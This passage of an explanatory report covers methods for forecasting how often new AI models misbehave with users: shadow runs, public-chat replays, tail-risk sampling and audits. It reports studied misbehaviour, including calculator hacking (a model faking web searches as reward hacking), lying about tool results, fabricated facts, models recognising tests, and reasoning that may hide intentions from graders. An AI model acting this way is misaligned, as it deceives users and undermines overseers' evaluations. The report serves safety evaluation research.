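| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4, harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0% → 21.0% | Challenging Prompts |

Sexual content in GPT-5.2 is the most worrying of these. Both methods predicted an improvement, but the real rate rose by two-thirds.

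Over all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. When the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover are included, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

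The gap between 12 and seven comes from five cases, three of them about extremism. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change each time, which the study counted as wrong. This is a weakness, because a test that every model passes can't detect a regression. But predicting no change is a milder error than predicting the wrong direction, which Challenging Prompts did in three of the 13 cases.

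The evidence favouring the simulation is weaker when small changes are included. The two methods differed in eight of the 27 cases, and the simulation was right in six of those. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the simulation would happen about one time in seven. For GPT-5.4, the only update with forecasts fixed in advance, each method got seven of nine directions right. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two.

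A developer also can't use the 12-out-of-13 result to judge how far to trust a forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. The cases where the simulation predicted a large change are more useful. By the study's rounded figures, it predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those, and in seven the real change was also that large. In one of the two where the direction was wrong, simulated violent wrongdoing fell from 14.8 to 6.2 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9.

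### Predicting how often it will happen

The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the real rate by dividing the larger of the two by the smaller. According to OpenAI, the median error was 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are about a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that repeated the old rates would probably correlate strongly.

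The simulation also tended to understate changes. In ten of the 12 large changes whose direction it got right, the simulated change was smaller than the real one. For sexual content involving minors, the simulated rate rose from 7.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 7.9 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 7.2 to 12.3. This counts as a correct prediction in the study, but few developers would act on a rise of 8%. Part of the understatement comes from selection, because picking the cases with the largest real changes favours those that chance had exaggerated.

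The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some very good results and some very bad ones. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
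| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.4 did this three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Challenging Prompts has no test for this behaviour. However, the simulation did not predict the increase in emotional reliance, where the real rate rose two and a half times.

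### What the registered tests found

Researchers can fool themselves by choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and tests on a public site, the Open Science Framework. They scored each forecast with a loss based on how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true:

loss = −[*θ* log *p* + (1 − *θ*) log(1 − *p*)]

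*p* is the forecast and *θ* is the real rate. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, and it gives most weight to common behaviour because the first term is multiplied by *θ*. Compared with the previous-rate baseline, the simulation's loss was 0.00100 higher on fabricated facts and 0.00097 lower on lying about tools. Its better forecast for extremism lowered its loss by only 0.00001. The overall result therefore reflects forecasts of frequent deception more than forecasts of the most serious harms.

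The simulation had a lower loss than the previous-rate baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave *p* = 0.66, so the study found no evidence that simulating GPT-5.4 was more accurate overall than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of that difference in average loss, though the baseline's average would still be slightly lower without it.

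One reason is that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a baseline that assumes no change is hard to beat. The simulation had the smaller error in three of the nine categories whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the 11 whose rates changed more. The second comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the baseline was bound to have a large error. Still, developers run the test to find changes, and a baseline that always predicts none can't detect a regression.

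The simulation had a lower loss than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the average difference across all nine gave *p* = 0.047. The researchers calculated this by reversing the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible combinations. In 24 of them (4.7%), the average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average did.

That result has a complicated history. The researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was out and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. While analysing the results, they found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The table shows the *p*-value at each stage:

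| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised version, 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers say the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They describe only the first version as predating the release, and that version did not clearly beat either baseline. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages and correcting errors that had helped their case.

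The revision didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4, so the published estimate was closer.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model opens its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic, then behaves as though it had searched the web. Someone who asked about the cost of a rail season ticket, for example, might think the model had looked up the fare when it had only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, so training presumably rewarded the model for appearing to search. It was the most common misaligned behaviour observed in GPT-5.1 in the study.

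The researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that it would have found the problem before release. This is encouraging, because the older model's conversations didn't need to contain the trick for the new model to produce it. But this was a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that release didn't provide a second test.

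Predicting the rate of a known fault was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the update had nearly eliminated the problem, when it had become three times as common.

Williams and colleagues traced the cause with the 5.4→5.4 run, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations. It splits the error into two parts:

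forecast ÷ real rate = (5.4→5.2 ÷ 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 ÷ real rate)

The first part is prefix error, the effect of using conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. The second part is environment error, which comes from the test setup or from chance.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two parts of the error multiply, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since changed this. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so it could easily be more sensitive to such differences than a category like hateful language.

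This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can fix a faulty environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But the two kinds of error can cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove the environment was sound. Developers also can't fully separate the two before release, because that requires the new model's real conversations.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

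A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users. OpenAI notes in its research on metagaming (reasoning about how one is being overseen or graded) that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Real conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from real use or a test. Other monitors read the model's private reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested or was thinking about oversight. The traditional evaluations in the comparison included coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests for scheming.

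| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. On the other two measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The detector seemed to identify traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled as tests mostly came from users doing homework or trying out the model.

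The comparison shows an advantage over artificial tests, but not over Challenging Prompts, which the researchers left out. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its evaluations also use production conversations and avoid the problem. GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own deployment, whereas in a real shadow run the candidate reads earlier replies that another model wrote. Those replies might give it a clue, and this experiment couldn't measure that effect.

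The result may not hold for newer models either. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. This makes realistic prompts more valuable but monitors that read the reasoning less dependable. The comparison between real and simulated traffic would need to be repeated on Astra before assuming the result still applies.

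### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, so OpenAI's team tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access and agreed that their chats could be published without identifying details.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the graded results with each model's real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When used to predict which of two models would have the lower real rate, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing (*p* = 0.0025).

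*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the experiment to five OpenAI models. In that study, 95% of the forecasts made from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to about 110 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to judge most updates. Replayed WildChat conversations did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, so old conversations can still expose a new model's faults.

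Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the graders, the average WildChat error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In the extended experiment, the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, about threefold, which makes sense because a confident answer may look the same whether or not the model had doubts.

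Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six categories linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among the six. A few rates close to zero may have inflated the 37-fold figure. But it is plausible that WildChat predicts agentic failures less well, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

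### Comparing models from different companies

Because anyone can use WildChat, it also allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. It used no fixed list of categories because the companies have different rules about what their models may say.

The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI model judging its competitors might favour OpenAI's own models. They repeated the test with OpenAI's older o3 model as the judge, and only five of the 105 pairs of models changed places. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but both judges came from OpenAI and could share the same bias.

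A comparison with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, gives some outside support. Petri uses invented conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

Everyday chats and tests for serious misbehaviour agree surprisingly closely. The researchers suggest that WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safety that also shows in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as poor refusals and invented facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious harm. They don't know which explanation is right. Neither ranking shows how often the other companies' models misbehave with real users, because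 those companies' production data is private.

### Later forecasts and independent checks

OpenAI has kept using the method but has published little to show whether the later forecasts came true. In April 2026, the GPT-5.5 system card called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. However, OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms, which might affect the two models differently.

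OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts when it prepared its next release. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the simulation had changed too much for the old estimates and the new production rates to be comparable. In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in the measurement or the traffic rather than from a safer model.

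The newer simulation seems more realistic. When GPT-5.5 answered prefixes from its own conversations, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, and most of the larger differences were in rare categories where chance could explain them. This test measures only the environment error for a model already in use. A forecast for a new model can also be wrong because what users ask has changed or because tools affect the new model differently.

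For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, so that faults common to both would mostly cancel out. It predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing several categories. One of these changes could therefore easily be a false alarm.

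The evidence for coding agents is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 using simulated tools, but didn't report how they turned out. OpenAI says in its later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' results come from simulation, and the ratio could be different in real use.

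No one seems to have independently replicated the main study. Its researchers worked for OpenAI, tested the company's models on its private data, and used an OpenAI model as the grader. They registered their forecasts publicly, which limits how far they could adjust them afterwards, but outsiders can't check the outcomes. The "real" rates also come from the grader's labels. If the grader missed half of all extremist replies in both the simulation and production, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly even though both were half the true rate.

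Outsiders can rerun the WildChat part, but only a developer can compare the results with what its own users experienced. Williams and colleagues have asked other AI companies to test how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour. WildChat's conversations all come from early versions of ChatGPT, and such tests would also show whether they work equally well for other companies' models.

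## How rare can a harmful behaviour be before these tests miss it?

A shadow run of a million replies will almost certainly contain a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies, but probably not one that occurs once in ten million. The scanner may also fail to detect a fault that does appear.

### Why the chances multiply

A shadow run detects a harmful behaviour only if the sample includes a message that can trigger it, the candidate shows the behaviour in its reply, and the scanner flags that reply.

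Suppose one user message in 100,000 asks about two medicines that are dangerous together. The candidate wrongly calls them safe in 5% of its answers, and the scanner catches 80% of those. In a run of a million prefixes, the expected number of flagged replies is:

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4

About two in three test runs would flag no instances of this advice. If the service sends 100 million replies a day after release, the candidate will give the advice about 50 times a day.

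A perfect scanner would only raise the expected number to 0.5. Generating 20 replies to every prefix would raise it to 8, but would require 20 million replies. Running 20 million different prefixes once each would take about as much computing and would be better, because the result would depend less on which dangerous questions happened to be in the sample. Repeated sampling makes sense mainly when the developer already knows which prefixes are risky.

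### What a clean run rules out

If a behaviour occurs at rate *p*, the chance that *N* independent replies contain none of it is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*N*. A developer who finds no cases in *N* replies can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

| Replies with no cases | Upper limit per 100,000 | Cases a day at that limit, with 100 million replies a day |
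|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.03 | 30 |

These limits assume a perfect scanner. One that catches half of the cases doubles every limit.

Comparing two versions takes more data than ruling out a high rate. In the real traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, hateful replies rose from about 18 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39 with GPT-5.4. The usual formula for the number of replies needed from each version is:

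*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the change. The rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are those of the two versions. For 18 and 39 per 100,000, *n* is about 101,000. Smaller changes and rarer harms need far more:

| Current model, per 100,000 | Candidate, per 100,000 | Replies needed per version |
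|---|---|---|
| 18 | 39 | 101,000 |
| 18 | 22 | 1.96 million |
| 1 | 2 | 2.35 million |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 23.5 million |

The formula treats the two sets of replies as independent, so a paired test on the same prefixes may need somewhat fewer replies. False alarms increase the number needed. If a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, as in the earlier base-rate example, detecting the rise from 18 to 39 would take about 457,000 replies per version.

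### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI says Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit presumably comes from the sample size, which was about 200,000 conversations from each older model. A behaviour that occurred at exactly that rate would appear once on average in such a sample, but 37% of samples would contain none.

One case in 200,000 replies is also a poor basis for an estimate, because it is compatible with any rate from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000. To measure a rate of one in 200,000 to within roughly 20%, a developer would need about 25 cases, and therefore five million replies. So the floor is roughly the rate at which a behaviour begins to show up. OpenAI's example of a failure beyond reach is one that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing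 it.

The other threshold, 2.86 per 100,000, is for faults that nobody has thought of yet. Williams and colleagues predicted in their registration that GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above that rate. They planned to check about 700,000 real conversations after release, and assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, so they allowed each a 0.5% risk of error, for a total of 5%.

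A fault that appears 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000 (2.86 per 100,000) will appear fewer than ten times in 0.5% of such samples.

The audit found nothing new, but this supports the prediction only if the assumption of perfect recall is roughly right. If the audit noticed a new fault only after it had appeared 50 times, the threshold would be about 10 per 100,000. The threshold would also be 10 per 100,000 if the developer applied the same rule to a shadow run of 200,000 replies, even with perfect recall above ten cases. Serious harms can easily be rarer than that, as extremist replies from GPT-5.2 were.

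### Harm that the scanner passes

All of these limits depend on the scanner's sensitivity, which people can't measure by reading random replies. Suppose the scanner flags 20 harmful replies in a run and misses another 20 among a million replies that it passes, so its sensitivity is 50%. If people read 10,000 of the passed replies at random, they will find 0.2 harmful ones on average, and 82% of the time they will find none.

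They would learn very little from finding none. By the 3/*N* rule, the million unflagged replies could still contain up to 300 harmful ones, so the sensitivity could be from 6% to 100%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, people would have to read about 150,000 replies, which would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each.

They can do better by reading the unflagged replies that scored closest to the scanner's threshold. If 15 of the 20 harmful replies are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, reading those 10,000 will find the 15. The other five got very low scores, and they may be the most worrying because they show which kinds of harm the scanner can't detect. Adding known harmful replies to the run would also test the scanner, but only on harms that someone thought to include.

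### Sampling risky messages more heavily

The same idea works for choosing prefixes. For future versions of their method, Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer sample dangerous subjects more heavily than their share of traffic, then correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of logged messages as risky, and the candidate gives harmful replies to 100 per 100,000 of them. A uniform sample of 100,000 messages would contain about one such reply. If the developer instead draws 50,000 messages from the risky group and 50,000 from the rest, the risky half should contain about 50. If the other half contains none, the estimate is:

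0.01 × 50/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 1 per 100,000

Fifty cases give a standard error of about 14% for the risky group, a large improvement. But finding no cases among the other 50,000 messages only limits the rate there to about 6 per 100,000, which is six times the overall estimate of 1 per 100,000. A single harmful reply in that group would triple the overall estimate, because each sampled message there represents 99 times as much traffic as one from the risky group. The method therefore works well for harms that arise where the developer expects them, but hardly helps with harms that arise elsewhere.

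### One prompt, thousands of replies

Once the developer has a risky prompt, they still need to know how often the model fails on it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When they generated one reply per question by always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per question, it answered 74.0% of the questions harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

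Some of that rise could come from the automated judge's false alarms, which also add up over 10,000 replies. These false alarms were probably rare, since the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of the questions put to Olmo-3-7B, but its mistakes may differ between models.

Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described, and took replies from that version instead. It gives harmful answers far too often, so each harmful reply gets a weight that corrects for this:

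estimate = average of *h* × *p*(reply) / *q*(reply)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, *p* is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and it is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of these. The average is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A developer who sampled 1,000 replies from the original model would usually have seen no harmful ones.

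The unsafe version has to stay close to the original, or a few replies with very large weights will dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed its predictions with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and used 10% of the questions to find the best settings. Their estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested innocent but leading questions, where the method estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination at least as accurately as ordinary sampling.

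Estimates of one in a million, where the method would be most useful, are largely unverified. A brute-force run of 10,000 replies gives little information about probabilities much below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out questions for which brute force had found no harm. Importance sampling also can't correct the judge's errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag a reply.

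Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 rewrites. That gap shows the range, not the typical change. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers sooner.

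For a shadow run, this means a safe reply to one logged message is weak evidence of how the model would reply to the many other wordings of the same request. The method needs the model's weights, which the developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single messages and on models that answer without a reasoning stage, though they describe how to extend the calculation to longer conversations and reasoning models.

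### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A service will receive far more prompts than anyone can test, and the worst of them will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that this growth follows a pattern. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and they look at how the highest such probability rises as the number of prompts grows. In a simplified example, the developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest:

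| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | −log₁₀ of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 1.2 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the last column by two-thirds. Jones and colleagues fit the line through the ten riskiest prompts in a test set. They use the score −log(−log *p*), which follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The score comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as the worst flood in a century from shorter records.

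The researchers tested the forecasting method on prompts, written by a Claude model, that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this needs no repeated sampling. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

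Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they would falsely reassure a developer. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

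These results cover growth of up to a thousandfold, with test prompts and later prompts drawn from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. The method also works only if the worst cases follow the same pattern as the nearly worst ones. If a model misbehaves only in response to a certain phrase that appears in none of the test prompts, the ten highest scores will not reveal the danger.

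In a related forecast, Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. They split the questions at random, so rewrites of the same question probably ended up in both groups, which makes this easier than predicting the risk from new subjects.

### Probabilities too small to sample

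The hardest case is estimating how often a stream of inputs will produce a rare output that no test has ever produced. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this in tiny models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random strings of tokens and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

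One approach again used importance sampling, this time on the inputs. It searches for strings that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such a string. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

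Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because some triggers may be impossible to find by search. Their extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash will appear.

Extrapolation assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this mainly leads it to overestimate rare events. Importance sampling tends to underestimate them, because for the rarest tokens it often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted for these zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not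 have.

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If each step has a one in ten chance given the step before, six steps reach an event with a one in a million chance. When they counted overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, the method did better than extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer that bias.

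These methods are not ready for a shadow run, because the experiments concern single tokens in very small models, whereas a harmful reply can take thousands of forms. Wu and Hilton suggest handling this variety by having another model judge the reply and treating the judge's "yes" as the rare token, but they did not test it.

Searching for failures is more practical today. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the research lab Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour, and calculates a lower bound on how strongly a model tends towards it. In a case from the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, an agent playing a depressed user got an open Qwen model to recommend self-injury. A search like this can show that a failure exists, but not how many users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too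 rare to come up in practice, and can miss ones that do by looking in the wrong place.

### What a larger sample does not fix

More data helps only with harms that can appear in the sample and that the graders can detect. Williams and colleagues graded 20 categories and audited for new kinds of misalignment, but not for new kinds of disallowed content. If a candidate model began steering patients towards one brand of medicine, it might do so thousands of times in a run without triggering any of the 20 graders.

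A sample of old traffic, however large, can't reveal a harmful behaviour if its trigger never appears in that traffic. For example, last month's conversations contain no questions about a medicine approved next month, and the trigger phrases planted in the fine-tuning experiments would never appear there either.

New tools cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the candidate can make payments and the current model can't, few old conversations will include a request for a payment. Williams and colleagues say that their results aren't evidence that the method can handle such a large change in capabilities, and that sampling risky prefixes more heavily wouldn't be enough. The developer can write new conversations that use the tool, but these won't show how often real users encounter harmful behaviour.

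Some harmful behaviour can also be visible only across several replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. One such offer is harmless. In a shadow run, the candidate would write only the last of the eight replies, so even ten million prefixes would not show whether it would repeat the offer that many times by itself. The same limit applies to more serious patterns, such as gradually encouraging a delusion.

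Perhaps the least visible problem is that the graders depend on written reasoning. Suppose each version knowingly states something false in 300 of every 100,000 replies. The current model's private reasoning reveals this in 80% of those cases and the candidate's in 40%, and a grader like OpenAI's counts only the cases revealed. The measured rate falls from 240 to 120 per 100,000, so the candidate appears to make knowingly false statements half as often, although nothing has changed for users. A larger sample would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models might reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

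### Auditing without a list of harms

Testers can catch some unlisted harms by having a model read conversations and report anything that seems wrong, without giving it a list of categories. In Sheahan's method, reasoning models look through ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, consider whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it, and group the cases by theme.

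This finds faults that are hard to see in the reply itself. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The code looked reasonable until the user reported that all the data had gone.

Sheahan reports that conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. A worsening mood is therefore a useful signal but a weak filter. If 10% of conversations show one, they will contain only about 18% of the violations, and the other 82% will be in conversations where the user's mood did not worsen. Flattery, for example, might leave users happy.

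The judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. More capable judges agreed more with human experts on how serious a problem was and were better at detecting real problems. Sheahan measured this on a test set with an unusually high share of bad behaviour, which provides enough cases but doesn't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in ordinary traffic.

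The main obstacle to using this method in a shadow run is that it needs the user's next message, and users don't see the new model's replies. Another model could play the user, but in the Excel case it would not know about the lost data unless the test ran the code. The method therefore works better on the current model's conversations before a shadow run, where it can add new categories to the list, and on the new model's conversations in the first days after release.

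The audit in Deployment Simulation examines the new model's replies without needing users' reactions to them, so it can work before release. The one fault it is known to have caught, calculator hacking, was common. Rarer faults should be harder to detect, because three odd replies in 200,000 look more like isolated mistakes than a new kind of behaviour.

A developer could measure the audit's detection rate by planting faults. Someone outside the audit team would invent several new kinds of misbehaviour, insert examples into the stored replies at rates from 1 to 100 per 100,000, and record which ones the audit reported. The measured rate would replace the assumption of perfect recall, at least for faults like the invented ones.

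## How should the scores decide whether a version is released?

A shadow run gives the developer an estimated change for each kind of harm and a measure of how much of it could be chance. The developer needs a rule for turning those figures into a decision, preferably one written before anyone sees the results. The obvious rule, to release the candidate unless a test finds it significantly worse, is flawed because a candidate passes more easily when the developer collects less data.

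### When "no significant difference" means little

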